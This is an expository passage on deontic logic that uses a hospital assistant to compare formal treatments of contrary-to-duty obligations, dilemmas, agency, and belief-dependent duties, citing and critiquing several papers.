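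3. O(n/d), because v3 is the best world with disclosure, and there is a notice there.
4. d, because the assistant discloses at v4.

Neither conditional is redundant. If v3 and v4 swapped ranks, only premise 3 would be false, and if v1 and v2 swapped ranks, only premise 2 would be false.

However, the operator does not determine what the assistant should do. At v4, d and O(n/d) are both true, but On is false and O¬n is true, because the best world has no notice in it. A program that acted on unconditional obligations would disclose the record and then give no notice.

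So the assistant has to condition on its circumstances, but not on everything that is true. At v4 it is also true that the assistant sends no notice. The best world with disclosure and no notice is v4, so if the assistant conditioned on all the facts, it would follow that it ought to send no notice. The assistant needs to take as given only what it can no longer change.

### Ideal and actual obligations

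José Carmo and Andrew Jones build this distinction into their logic. They have one operator for what is fixed given what the agents have decided, and a stronger one for what would be fixed whatever they decided. From conditional obligations they derive two kinds of unconditional obligation, actual (O_a) and ideal (O_i). According to the Internet Encyclopedia, the rule for actual obligations is:

If O(ψ/φ) is true, φ is fixed, and both ψ and ¬ψ are still possible, then O_a ψ.

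The rule for ideal obligations is the same with the stronger operator. Now suppose that the insurer has the record and nobody can recall it, that the assistant could have kept it private, and that the assistant can still decide whether to send a notice. Then:

- O_a n is true, because d is fixed and n is still open. The assistant actually ought to send a notice.
- O_i(¬d ∧ ¬n) is true. Ideally, the assistant ought to have disclosed nothing and sent no notice.

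These do not conflict, because the operators differ. The rule also does not produce the pragmatic oddity, because it cannot yield O_a ¬d when keeping the record private is no longer possible.

The Internet Encyclopedia objects that "ought" is not ambiguous in this way. The duty to keep the record private and the duty to send a notice seem to be duties of the same kind that apply at different times. The Encyclopedia also asks which kind of obligation guides action. They cannot both guide it, since no world satisfies both, and the Encyclopedia finds every other answer problematic too. I think it is workable in a hospital for the assistant to act on actual obligations and an auditor to use ideal ones to identify violations.

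*Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations* (2010) also finds that the system's axioms produce a form of Ross's paradox. Suppose somebody who waters the plants ought to water them and post a letter. The system then implies that they ought to either water the plants and post the letter or not water the plants. Those who think Ross's paradox is harmless can give the same reply here.

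Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, has a more serious objection to the latest version, from 2022. His example is an exam with the grades A, B, C, D and F:

1. If James's grade is A or B, it ought to be A. If it is C or D, it ought to be C.
2. In either case, it ought to be A or C. (Within each pair, "A or C" picks out the same grade as before.)
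3. So if the grade is A, B, C or D, it ought to be A or C. (What is obligatory in two contexts is obligatory in their union.)
4. So if the grade is B, C or D, it ought to be A or C. (An obligation persists in a narrower context if it is still possible to meet it.)
5. So if the grade is B, C or D, it ought to be C.

The conclusion is absurd because B is better than C. An assistant using the same logic that cannot reach the doctor at once might conclude that it ought to wait until next week, although it could reach her tomorrow. Ranked worlds avoid this by blocking step 4. The best grade among A, B, C and D is A, but the best among B, C and D is B, which is neither A nor C.

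Carmo and Jones's strongest system, from 1997, is worse. Kjos-Hanssen proves that every finite model of it has no obligations, only trivial ones, or a single world that agents ought to avoid. Once somebody has violated an obligation, the system makes every remaining possibility obligatory. If two worlds were still possible after the violation, each would be obligatory, and combining them would make an impossibility obligatory, which another axiom forbids. So an agent can violate a given obligation in only one world. The hospital example needs at least two, because an assistant that has disclosed the record may or may not send a notice. In later versions, Carmo and Jones weakened the axiom for combining obligations so that it applies only when both obligations can be met together.

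### Rules with exceptions

Another repair treats norms as rules for deriving obligations instead of sentences that are true or false. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) uses Plato's example that people ought to return what they have borrowed, but not if it is a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. In KD, p → Oq implies (p ∧ r) → Oq for every r, so the designer has to rewrite the rule to add an exception.

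A default rule has a condition, a conclusion and a list of assumptions. The conclusion follows if the condition is provable, unless somebody can prove that one of the assumptions is false. The hospital's premises then become three rules and a fact:

1. The assistant ought not to disclose the record, assuming that the patient has not consented.
2. If the assistant does not disclose, it ought not to send a notice.
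3. If the assistant discloses, it ought to send a notice.
4. The assistant discloses.

If the conditions apply only to facts, rule 2 does not apply, because the assistant did disclose. Rules 1 and 3 imply that the assistant ought not to have disclosed and ought to send a notice. The contradiction in KD arose from applying rule 2 as if the assistant had done what it ought to do. Input/output logics, which Piazza and Sabatini describe as an earlier alternative to modal logic, also keep facts and obligations separate.

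This separation blocks some plausible inferences. If the assistant ought to message the surgeon, and ought to attach the scan if it messages her, then it presumably ought to attach the scan. A system that applies its rules only to facts cannot draw this conclusion until the assistant has sent the message.

The designer also has to keep exceptions apart from violations. If the patient consents, rule 1 no longer applies and the disclosure is innocent. If she has not consented, rule 1 still applies and the assistant has broken it. A designer who made "the assistant does not disclose" one of the assumptions of rule 1 would have written a duty that disappears whenever somebody violates it. (Some philosophers regard default rules as a model of moral reasons in general.)

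### Can duties conflict?

Suppose the hospital has promised a patient not to tell anyone that he has HIV. It has also promised his partner, another patient, to tell her about any infection she may have been exposed to. If p is "the assistant tells the partner", both Op and O¬p seem true. In KD they can't both be true, since Op implies ¬O¬p by axiom D.

Philosophers who deny that there are genuine moral dilemmas accept this result. On their view, each promise gives the assistant a reason, and it ought to act on the weightier one. If neither is weightier, it ought to keep one promise or the other, and it may owe somebody an apology. If it were obliged to keep both, it would have obligations that it could not fulfil together, which conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can".

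Defenders of dilemmas reply that an agent in this position does wrong whatever it chooses. Bernard Williams argued that a person who breaks one promise to keep another may reasonably feel regret, even if she chose correctly, because the broken promise still bound her. Ruth Barcan Marcus added that rules are consistent if everyone could obey all of them in some possible world. Two promises can meet this condition and still conflict through bad luck.

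Some conflicts are the agent's own fault. In Kjos-Hanssen's example, James has proposed to both Alice and Beatrice, and both have accepted. Someone who denies that dilemmas exist can say that James's wrong was to propose twice, but this reply would not help an assistant that inherited conflicting promises from two departments.

A logic that allows dilemmas has to do more than drop axiom D. Suppose Op and O¬p are both true, and let r be "the assistant deletes the record":

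1. O(p ∨ r) (from Op, by weakening)
2. O(¬p ∧ r) (from 1 and O¬p, by combining them)
3. Or (from 2, by weakening)

So a conflict about one patient would oblige the assistant to delete the record. Van der Torre and Tan prevent this by dividing reasoning into two phases. An agent may combine obligations only in the first phase and weaken them only in the second, so it can never combine a weakened obligation with another one. The logic must also forbid combining Op and O¬p directly, because a contradiction implies everything. It still allows useful arguments. For example, if the assistant ought to message the doctor or the nurse, and ought not to message the nurse, it can combine these duties and conclude that it ought to message the doctor.

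Piazza and Sabatini put conflicting norms into separate, consistent sets of conclusions. They argue that an agent that accepted only undisputed conclusions would give up too many obligations. In the HIV case, one set would contain the duty to tell the partner and another the duty to keep the secret, and the hospital would still have to provide a way to choose between them.

A designer can use axiom D without settling the philosophical question. While she is writing the rules, she can use the contradictions it produces to find rules that conflict and need an order of priority. Once the assistant is running, a logic that tolerates conflicts is safer, because a conflict she missed will not make everything obligatory.

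### What an agent ought to do

Oφ means that φ ought to be the case, without specifying who should bring it about. For example, it ought to be the case that the patient recovers, but the assistant has no duty to make her recover. To express the assistant's duties, the designer needs the operator [i stit φ], "agent i sees to it that φ", which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced in 1988.

Its semantics uses branching time, as Rao and Georgeff's logic of intention does. A history is one complete course of events, and an agent's choices at a moment sort the histories that pass through it into groups. By choosing an action, the agent rules out every history outside one group, but it cannot select a single history within the group. The truth clause is:

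[i stit φ] is true at a moment on a history if and only if φ is true on every history in the group that i chooses at that moment.

Many versions also require φ to be false on at least one history through the moment, so that no agent counts as seeing to it that two and two make four.

Suppose the assistant can send a message or wait. If it sends the message, the doctor reads it on some histories and ignores it on others. The assistant can see to it that the message goes out, but not that the doctor knows the result. If the hospital requires the assistant to make sure she knows, the assistant needs a further action, such as telephoning until she answers. Van Berkel (2023) distinguishes ten interpretations of "ought implies can" in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, and a designer has to decide which of them the assistant's duties must satisfy.

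The obvious way to express an agent's duty is O[i stit φ]: at the best worlds, the agent sees to it that φ. John Horty argued against this with an example about gambling, which I adapt here. The assistant has a new channel that is fast but loses messages when the network is down, and an old one that always works slowly. The numbers give the value of each outcome:

| Action | Network up | Network down |
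|---|---|---|
| Use the new channel | 10 | 0 |
| Use the old channel | 5 | 5 |
| Send nothing | 0 | 0 |

The assistant uses the new channel in the best outcome, so O[i stit φ] is true if φ is "the message goes through the new channel". But if the assistant does not know the state of the network and cannot affect it, using that channel is a gamble, and it seems wrong to call it a duty.

Horty's 2001 account compares actions instead of outcomes. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever happens outside the agent's control, and better in at least one case. When the agent has finitely many choices, it ought to see to it that φ if every undominated action guarantees φ. Sending the message through either channel dominates sending nothing, and neither channel dominates the other. The assistant therefore ought to send the message, but has no duty to use a particular channel.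 Van Berkel reports that Murakami proved in 2005 that a set of axioms for Horty's "ought" is sound and complete, and that the logic is decidable. Van Berkel's thesis adds operators for time.

### The miners' puzzle

Dominance gives too little guidance in a puzzle that Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discussed in 2010. Ten miners are trapped, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Flood water is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, and blocking the other kills all ten. If the rescuers block neither, one miner dies.

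| Action | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if they are in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Most people think the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Dominance does not support this judgment, because no action dominates another. Reasoning with ordinary conditionals leads to a conclusion that contradicts it. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B.

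Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, published in May, proposes a deontic action model logic that uses averages instead. Each world has a number for its desirability, here the number of miners saved. Each available action keeps the worlds compatible with it and removes the others, so blocking A leaves one world where the miners are in A and ten survive, and another where they are in B and none do. The logic then averages over the worlds the agent cannot tell apart, treating them as equally likely. Its new formula O_i(α|φ) means that agent i ought to do α under the condition φ, and it is true if:

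- i can do α,
- φ is true after i does α, and
- the average value of α is at least as high as that of every alternative.

If φ is a logical truth, the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. If they learned that the miners were in A, blocking A would score 10, and they ought to do it.

The condition φ only has to be true after the action, though, and unlike learning φ, it does not change the averages. At a world where the miners are in A and nine survive, the rescuers ought to block neither shaft "under the condition" that the miners are in A. Under a conditional obligation over ranked worlds, they ought to block A. A designer should therefore not use this formula for contrary-to-duty obligations.

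One of the printed axioms is also wrong. It makes O_i(α|¬φ) equivalent to "i can do α, and O_i(α|φ) is false". If φ is a contradiction, O_i(α|φ) is always false, so the axiom makes every action the agent can perform obligatory, including blocking A. At this step, the soundness proof leaves out the requirement that α have the highest average. Adding that requirement to the axiom solves the problem.

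Cignarale also applies the logic to a hospital case in which Alice must choose between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works, but is useless if the patient has a certain allergy. The second works 40% of the time, with or without the allergy. The patient has the allergy, and Bethany knows this but Alice does not. From Alice's point of view, the first drug has an average value of 50 and the second 40, so she ought to give the first. If Bethany told her about the allergy, the first drug's value would drop to 0 and Alice ought to give the second. Cignarale concludes that Bethany ought to inform Alice, provided that Alice then knows about the allergy and ought to give the second drug.

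This is close to the duty of the hospital assistant, and the designer would not have to write it as a separate rule. But informing Alice and doing nothing both have an average value of 20, because whether or not Bethany speaks, her model contains one world where Alice gives the useless drug and one where she gives the other. Without the condition about Alice, the logic implies both that Bethany ought to inform Alice and that Bethany ought to do nothing. Doing nothing would be the worse option only if Bethany's calculation included a prediction that Alice will act on what she learns.

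## When a belief creates a duty: combining the operators

In Cignarale's hospital case, Bethany ought to speak because she knows about an allergy and Alice does not. The operator O alone cannot express that reason. The hospital assistant's first rule is similar in that the assistant's belief creates a duty concerning what the doctor knows.

### One model, several relations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways of combining modal logics, and fusion is the simplest. As in the earlier four-world model, each operator keeps its own accessibility relation over a shared set of worlds, and the designer combines the axioms of the separate logics.

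Fusion puts the operators into one language but does not connect them. In any model where the assistant believes that the potassium is high, the designer can redraw the obligation arrows and leave the belief arrows alone. The belief therefore never implies a duty to tell anyone. The connection has to come from an extra axiom, called a bridge principle. Gerhard Schurz, who was studying David Hume's question of whether an "ought" can follow from an "is", defined it as a schema in which some letter occurs at least once in the scope of each of the two operators. Here is an example:

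Oφ → B_i Oφ

One principle linking obligation to belief is that whenever something is obligatory, the assistant believes it is obligatory. In a possible-worlds model, this requires that any world that is ideal by the standards of a world the assistant considers possible is also ideal by the standards of the actual world. The principle suits rules that the assistant can look up, but it is too strong for a duty that depends on a blood test result the laboratory has not sent.

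Bridge principles can imply more than the designer expects. Suppose the assistant never forgets, so it will always know whatever it knows now. At eight o'clock it knows that it does not know whether the potassium is high. By the principle, it will always know that it does not know this, so it can never learn the result. The Encyclopedia uses an example of this form to question whether perfect recall should apply to every formula.

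Another method, the product of two logics, imposes bridge principles automatically. It evaluates formulas at pairs of points, one from each logic, which makes the operators commute. For belief and obligation, this would give B_i Op ↔ OB_i p, so the assistant would believe that the doctor ought to have the result exactly when it ought to believe that she has it. But when a message bounces, a good assistant believes that she ought to have the result and does not believe that she has it. Fusion is the better choice here because the designer can pick each bridge principle separately.

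The framework of Wiegel's thesis is DEAL, van den Hoven and Lokhorst's combination of obligation, knowledge, belief and agency. In a proposition he defended alongside the thesis, Wiegel recommends such combined logics for describing how an agent ought to behave morally, but thinks they help little in building an agent that does so. In *Combining Moral Theory, Modal Logic and MAS to Create Well-Behaving Artificial Agents*, Wiegel and van den Berg (2009) write rules for the hospital assistant in this language. They use it informally, so we have to choose axioms to find out what their formulas imply. The usual ones are enough: KD for obligation, KD45 for belief, S5 for knowledge, and for stit the principle that whatever an agent sees to is true.

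### Doing what one believes to be good

The first formula is:

B_i(Gφ) → O[i stit φ]

Wiegel and van den Berg read it as "if i believes that φ is good, i ought to bring φ about". (G means "good" here and has nothing to do with the goal operator G_i.) But their paper also defines Gφ as "φ is not obligatory", presumably by mistake. Under that definition, the assistant would have to do whatever it believes it has no duty to do. The definition also makes the logic inconsistent. Let c be a contradiction, such as "the doctor has the result and does not have it":

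1. ¬Oc (in KD, no contradiction is obligatory)
2. B_i ¬Oc, which by the definition is B_i(Gc) (from 1, by necessitation for belief)
3. O[i stit c] (from 2, by the formula)
4. Oc (from 3, since whatever an agent sees to is true)

Lines 1 and 4 contradict each other.

The intended reading avoids this, but it lets a mistaken moral belief create a duty. Suppose the assistant has come to believe from the insurer's letters that it is good for insurers to know every diagnosis. The formula then implies that the assistant ought to see to it that the insurer knows this patient's diagnosis. The privacy rule forbids this, and axiom D does not allow both obligations to hold. A designer who keeps the formula, the privacy rule and D has therefore assumed that the assistant will never have this belief.

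Moving O to the front helps:

O(B_i(Gφ) → [i stit φ])

This means that the assistant ought not to both believe something is good and fail to bring it about. Logicians say that O has wide scope here, because it governs the whole conditional, and narrow scope in the original, where it governs only the second half. If φ is "the insurer knows the diagnosis", the wide-scope formula and the privacy rule together imply O¬B_i(Gφ). So the assistant ought not to believe it is good for the insurer to know, which is the right result.

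Both versions are still too demanding. The assistant may correctly believe that the patient's recovery would be good but be unable to make her recover. Under the narrow-scope formula, it then has a duty it cannot fulfil. If there is also no ideal world in which it makes her recover, the wide-scope formula implies that it ought not to believe that her recovery would be good. Both formulas need the further condition that the assistant can bring φ about.

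### Informing the doctor

For the duty to inform the doctor, g, Wiegel and van den Berg write:

O(B_i φ → [i stit K_g φ])

They explain it as a duty that arises once the assistant believes φ. That explanation has narrow scope, and the formula has wide scope. In KD, the formula and B_i φ together do not imply that the assistant ought to inform the doctor. A model with two worlds proves it. Let φ be "the potassium is high":

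| World | φ | Assistant believes φ | Assistant sees to it that the doctor knows φ | Ideal world from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | true | yes | no | v |
| v | false | no | no | v |

The assistant does not believe φ at v, so the conditional is true there and the whole formula is true at w. B_i φ is also true at w. But O[i stit K_g φ] is false at w, because the potassium is normal at v and nobody can know that it is high. The assistant's belief at w makes no difference, since in KD an obligation depends only on what is true at the ideal worlds. The duty would follow from OB_i φ, which means that the assistant ought to believe that the potassium is high. But OB_i φ is false if patients are well at the ideal worlds and the assistant is right about them there.

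With those two ideals, the formula is also redundant, like O(d → n) in Chisholm's paradox, because they imply O¬B_i φ.

The second problem is that the assistant can comply by avoiding the belief. "If the assistant believes φ, it informs the doctor" is equivalent to "the assistant does not believe φ, or it informs the doctor". An assistant that deletes every blood test unread has no beliefs about potassium, so it complies. Giving up the belief was a good way to comply with the first formula because that belief was false and harmful, but here the belief is true and the doctor needs it.

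The narrow-scope version matches the explanation:

B_i φ → O[i stit K_g φ]

Now the duty does arise from the belief, but so does something absurd:

1. B_i φ (the assistant believes that the potassium is high)
2. O[i stit K_g φ] (from 1, by the narrow-scope formula)
3. OK_g φ (from 2, since whatever an agent sees to is true)
4. Oφ (from 3, since whatever anyone knows is true)

So the patient's potassium ought to be high. Philosophers call this the paradox of epistemic obligation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, the guards ought to know that the bank is being robbed, and it follows that the bank ought to be robbed.

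Axiom D makes the problem worse because O¬φ rules out Oφ. If B_i φ implies Oφ, the assistant cannot believe that anything forbidden has happened. Suppose φ is "the insurer has the record", and the record ought to be private. The assistant can then never believe that there has been a breach, so the duty to report breaches never arises.

The narrow-scope formula has two further faults. If the assistant holds a false belief, it must see to it that the doctor knows a falsehood, which is impossible. The assistant can also still avoid the duty by deleting its mail, because it has no duty without the belief.

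A designer can close the last gap by adding a separate duty to stay informed. Let W_i φ abbreviate K_i φ ∨ K_i ¬φ, meaning "i knows whether φ". Then O[i stit W_i φ] requires the assistant to find out whether the potassium is high, and deleting the test violates this duty.

The same abbreviation repairs part of the duty to inform:

B_i φ → O[i stit W_g φ]

Knowing whether φ does not imply φ, so line 4 no longer follows. If the assistant is wrong, its duty is that the doctor should learn the truth, which is at least possible. But in KD, this duty still depends on worlds where the patient is well, and a doctor there who knows whether the potassium is high knows that it is not. So if the potassium ought to be normal, it also ought to be that the doctor knows it is normal, even though the actual patient's potassium is dangerously high. The same pragmatic oddity arises in Chisholm's paradox.

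Conditional obligation over ranked worlds avoids it:

O([i stit K_g φ] / φ ∧ B_i φ)

This formula is true if the assistant informs the doctor in the best of the worlds where the potassium is high and the assistant believes it is. The illness is now part of the condition, so the formula does not imply that the patient ought to be ill. It seems the best of these versions, but it leaves out the case in which the assistant wrongly believes the potassium is high, and the assistant cannot tell that case from the one the formula covers.

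### Informing the paramedics

The third formula is meant to permit the assistant to inform paramedics, m, in an emergency. It comes down to this:

P¬[i stit ¬K_m φ]

By the definition of P, this is equivalent to ¬O[i stit ¬K_m φ]: the assistant has no duty to keep the paramedics ignorant. That is much less than permission to tell them. Suppose the patient wears an emergency tag that paramedics can scan if they notice it. The assistant has three options:

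| Action | Do the paramedics learn φ? | [i stit K_m φ] | ¬[i stit ¬K_m φ] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send them the record | Yes | true | true |
| Do nothing | Only if they notice the tag | false | true |
| Disable the tag | No | false | false |

If the only ideal option is to do nothing, the third formula is true, because the assistant does not keep anyone ignorant by doing nothing. But sending the record is then forbidden, so an assistant built to this specification could see the paramedics overlook the tag and not be permitted to tell them about it.

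The permission that the hospital wants is:

P[i stit K_m φ]

This implies the weaker formula, because an agent that sees to it that the paramedics know φ does not see to it that they don't. Like the duty to inform the doctor, it is subject to the paradox of epistemic obligation. P[i stit K_m φ] implies Pφ, so if φ is that the patient has been poisoned, and poisoning is forbidden, the assistant is forbidden to tell the paramedics about it. Replacing K_m φ with W_m φ removes this consequence. The designer must also amend the privacy rule if it covers paramedics, since in KD nothing can be both permitted and forbidden.

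### Objective and subjective oughts

Suppose the laboratory has mixed up two samples, and the assistant believes on good evidence that a healthy patient's potassium is high. The assistant ought to warn the doctor given the information it has, but not given the facts. John Horty devised three puzzles that show why a logic of obligation needs to separate these judgments, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) build a logic around them in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*.

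In each puzzle, somebody puts a coin on a table and hides it from the agent. The agent may bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet. A correct bet wins €10 and a wrong one wins nothing. The puzzles differ only in what the agent gets for not betting: €5, €10 or nothing.

Horty's 2001 account compares actions over everything that is still open when the agent chooses. The coin is already on the table, so its position is no longer open, and the account evaluates the bets as if the agent could see it. This leads to a different problem in each puzzle:

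- With €5 for not betting, the best action is to bet on heads if the coin is heads, and on tails if it is tails. Either way the agent ought to gamble, and it can work this out. So it knows that it ought to gamble, though it could take a safe €5 and has no idea which bet would win.
- With €10 for not betting, the agent should obviously take the money. But a correct bet is equally good, so the account does not require this.
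- With nothing for not betting, the agent knows that it ought to win. It cannot knowingly win, so the knowledge does not help it choose.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen keep Horty's "ought" as the objective ought and add a subjective one. The subjective ought applies the same dominance test across every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one.

| For not betting | Objective ought | Subjective ought |
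|---|---|---|
| €5 | Gamble | No duty to gamble or to refrain |
| €10 | No duty to refrain | Refrain |
| Nothing | Win | Gamble, but no duty to win |

The last entry corrects an error in Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, who list all three actions as undominated in the third puzzle. By their definition, betting on heads dominates not betting, since it wins €10 if the coin is heads and loses nothing if it is tails. Their main conclusion still holds, because neither bet guarantees a win. The corrected result is also more sensible, since an agent with nothing to lose ought to bet.

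The third puzzle has a hospital version. The doctor is in either the operating theatre or the clinic, and the assistant does not know which. It can message only one of them before an operation starts. Its objective duty is to reach her, but its subjective duty is to message one of the two places, and it has not failed in that duty if she turns out to be in the other.

Horty's own solution sorts actions into types, so that "betting on heads" is the same type of action whichever way the coin lies. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that it leads to infinitely many axioms. They prove that a finite set of axioms is sound and complete for their own logic. However, their completeness proof allows the same outcome to have different values for the two oughts, which they concede has no philosophical basis.

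Two of their axioms are useful to a designer. If an agent subjectively ought to do something, then by the first axiom it can knowingly do it, and by the second it knows that it ought to, so the assistant has no subjective duties it doesn't know about. A third axiom is awkward because it implies that an agent subjectively ought to see to whatever it knows to be settled. An assistant that knows about an irreversible breach thus "ought" to see to it that the breach has happened. The stricter kind of stit operator, which requires that φ could have turned out false, would remove such duties.

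### Acting on a false belief

Subjective oughts depend on what the agent knows, and knowledge is never false, so they do not yet explain why an agent might be right to act on a false belief. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, take an example from the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly if he has eaten in the last eight hours. He had a full meal an hour before admission, but because of a mistake in his chart, the anaesthetist believes his stomach is empty. She gives him the anaesthetic and he dies.

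They add a third kind of ought, which they call doxastic, from the Greek for belief. Each agent assigns probabilities to situations, and believes whatever has a probability of 1. It doxastically ought to see to it that φ if φ results from every action that has the highest expected value by its own probabilities. With some invented values, the anaesthetist's choice looks like this:

| Action | Stomach empty | Stomach full (actual) |
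|---|---|---|
| Give the anaesthetic | 10 | 0 |
| Postpone the surgery | 5 | 5 |

The three oughts differ in this case. Objectively, she ought to postpone because the stomach is full. Subjectively, she has no duty either way because she does not know that the stomach is empty, and neither action dominates the other. Doxastically, she ought to give the anaesthetic because she assigns a probability of 1 to the stomach being empty.

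Cignarale's averages treated all the agent's possibilities as equally likely, whereas this logic uses the agent's own probabilities. It also allows the agent to learn something that it had ruled out. Ordinary probability theory defines conditional probability by dividing by the probability of what is learned. If the anaesthetist gave a probability of 0 to the patient's wife mentioning lunch, and she mentions it, this definition leaves the anaesthetist's new probabilities undefined. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen avoid the division by taking conditional probability as basic.

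They argue that the anaesthetist is not culpable, because her belief was false but justified. The definition of the doxastic ought does not mention justification, though. A language-model assistant that invented the claim that the patient's stomach was empty, and assigned it a probability of 1, would have the same doxastic duty as the anaesthetist who read the chart. A designer who wants to excuse only the anaesthetist has to add a condition on where the probabilities come from.

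The logic does treat false moral beliefs better than Wiegel and van den Berg's first formula does, because the values of outcomes belong to the model and not to the agent. An assistant doesn't acquire a doxastic duty to tell the insurer every diagnosis just because it thinks it good for the insurer to know. The agent's doxastic duties can change because of its mistakes about the patient's stomach, but not because of its mistakes about right and wrong.

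### Obligations that depend on knowledge

Eric Pacuit, Rohit Parikh and Eva Cogan proposed a different link in 2006. As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises it, an agent is obliged to perform an action if and only if it can perform the action and knows that doing so is good. The obligation lasts until the agent has performed the action.

This amounts to Wiegel and van den Berg's first formula, except that it replaces belief with knowledge and adds the missing condition about ability. An agent can only know what is true, so the assistant's mistaken view of insurers creates no duty.

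The Encyclopedia's example is a physician whose neighbour is having a heart attack. She has no obligation to help unless she knows about it. Once somebody tells her, she may be obliged to give him a certain drug, but this obligation disappears if she learns that he is allergic to it. The strict definition does not fit this last step, because if he is allergic, giving him the drug was never good, so she never knew that it was and never had the obligation. The example needs a weaker, defeasible kind of obligation, which new information can cancel.

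Under the strict definition, a physician could also avoid all obligations by not answering the door. The law partly prevents this by not accepting ignorance of the rules as an excuse. Hospitals can likewise let the assistant's duties depend on which test results it has received, but not on whether it has read the privacy policy. The duty to stay informed, O[i stit W_i φ], then has to cover results that the assistant could easily have looked up.

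### When belief, intention and obligation conflict

An agent's attitudes can conflict even when the specification's bridge principles are well chosen. Suppose the assistant intends to get a result to the doctor by breaking into her private phone, which it has a duty not to do. That duty is a reason to drop the intention, but Bratman's theory gives the assistant a general reason to keep its intentions.

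In *BIO Logical Agents*, Governatori and Rotolo (2007) handle such conflicts with defeasible logic, where a rule's conclusion stands unless a stronger rule defeats it. Their agents have beliefs, intentions and obligations, and an agent's type depends on which attitude prevails. In a social agent, obligations prevail over intentions, so a social assistant leaves the doctor's telephone alone.

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, describe three types:

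- In a realistic agent, beliefs override obligations and intentions.
- In a social agent, obligations override beliefs and intentions.
- In a deviant agent, intentions override beliefs and obligations.

Their "social" is broader than Governatori and Rotolo's, and taken literally it would be dangerous. An assistant whose obligations overrode its beliefs would conclude that the record is private because it ought to be, even if it had the log of the leak. A deviant assistant would make a similar mistake about its plans and keep sending messages through a server it had strong reason to think was down. For a hospital, the sensible order seems to be beliefs first, then obligations, then intentions, so that evidence alone determines what the assistant believes and its duties limit what it intends.

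Defeasible logic can also resolve the clash between the privacy rule and the permission to inform paramedics. The designer writes both rules and ranks the permission higher, so it defeats the prohibition only in an emergency. Waldner and colleagues use a rule of this form for a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is off limits, but a green sign permits the cube to enter it. They also have a rule for violations, under which the cube ought not to be in the centre, but if it is, it ought to leave. A hospital could write the ban on disclosure and the duty to send a breach notice in the same way.

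Their three robots are simpler than the definitions. The realistic one ignores the law and takes the best route it finds. The social one discards every action that it predicts will break the law. The deviant one gives each violation a penalty, equal by default to half a cell's length of progress, and breaks the law when the gain is larger than the penalty. Each type made 400 runs. The social robot kept the cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of its runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic robot, and reached its goal in 66.2%. The realistic and deviant robots reached the goal far more often than they obeyed the law.

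The social robot never chose a push that it expected to be illegal, but it still broke the law in about a third of its runs. One reason is that it predicted the results of its pushes from camera images, sometimes wrongly. Another may be that "the cube is in the cell" can refer to the cube's centre or to any part of it, and the measure of obedience used the stricter meaning. When Waldner and colleagues added a safety margin of 0.04 to allow for perception errors, obedience rose to 88.7% and the robot also reached its goal more often.

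## Acting on a moral reason and merely complying

A robot that keeps its cube out of a forbidden cell by luck scores as well on a measure of obedience as one that respects the rule. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, argues that accidental or mechanical conformity is not obedience. The distinction matters to a designer if agents that behave alike now would behave differently in other circumstances.

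### Three assistants that keep a secret

Suppose three assistants keep a patient's record from the insurer:

- The disconnected assistant has no link to the insurer and cannot send it anything.
- The filtered assistant has a mail routine that deletes the insurer's address from every message about a patient. Its programmer was thinking of the privacy rule, but the assistant has no beliefs about any rule.
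- The dutiful assistant could send the record, and keeps it private because it believes that it ought to.

Let d be "the assistant discloses the record", and let ◇[i stit d] mean that the assistant has a choice that would disclose it. The operators can state these differences:

| Assistant | ¬d | ◇[i stit d] | B_i O¬d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | true | false | false |
| Filtered | true | true | false |
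| Dutiful | true | true | true |

The entry for the filtered assistant's choices assumes that the mail routine is part of the assistant. If the routine is part of the environment instead, the filtered assistant cannot disclose the record either.

Wiegel uses a classification by the philosopher James Moor that makes a similar distinction. An implicit ethical agent is designed so that it cannot act unethically, whereas an explicit ethical agent reasons about ethics in situations its designers did not foresee. The dutiful assistant is closest to the explicit kind, which is the kind Wiegel wants to build. Castelfranchi goes further and says that a norm must be possible to violate, so on his view the disconnected assistant does not follow a norm.

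A hospital might still prefer the disconnected assistant, since a missing cable prevents disclosure more reliably than a moral reason does. But if the patient consents to the disclosure, the disconnected and filtered assistants still withhold her record, while the dutiful one can release it.

### Belief plus intention

The table does not state that the dutiful assistant keeps the secret because of its belief. An obvious candidate is:

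I_i ¬d ∧ B_i O¬d

The assistant intends not to disclose the record and believes that it ought not to. But both can also be true of an assistant that withholds the record only because each message to the insurer costs fifty cents. That assistant would send the record if messages became free.

Castelfranchi gives a similar everyday example. An old man on a bus wants your seat and thinks he has a right to it. He gets the seat if you get off at your stop, or if you stand up out of pity, out of fear, or because he offers you two dollars, but in none of these cases have you acknowledged his right. Castelfranchi points out that the man owes you gratitude if he gets the seat out of pity, but owes you nothing if he gets it by right. Castelfranchi also thinks that people who have internalised a norm need less surveillance, which probably matters most to a hospital.

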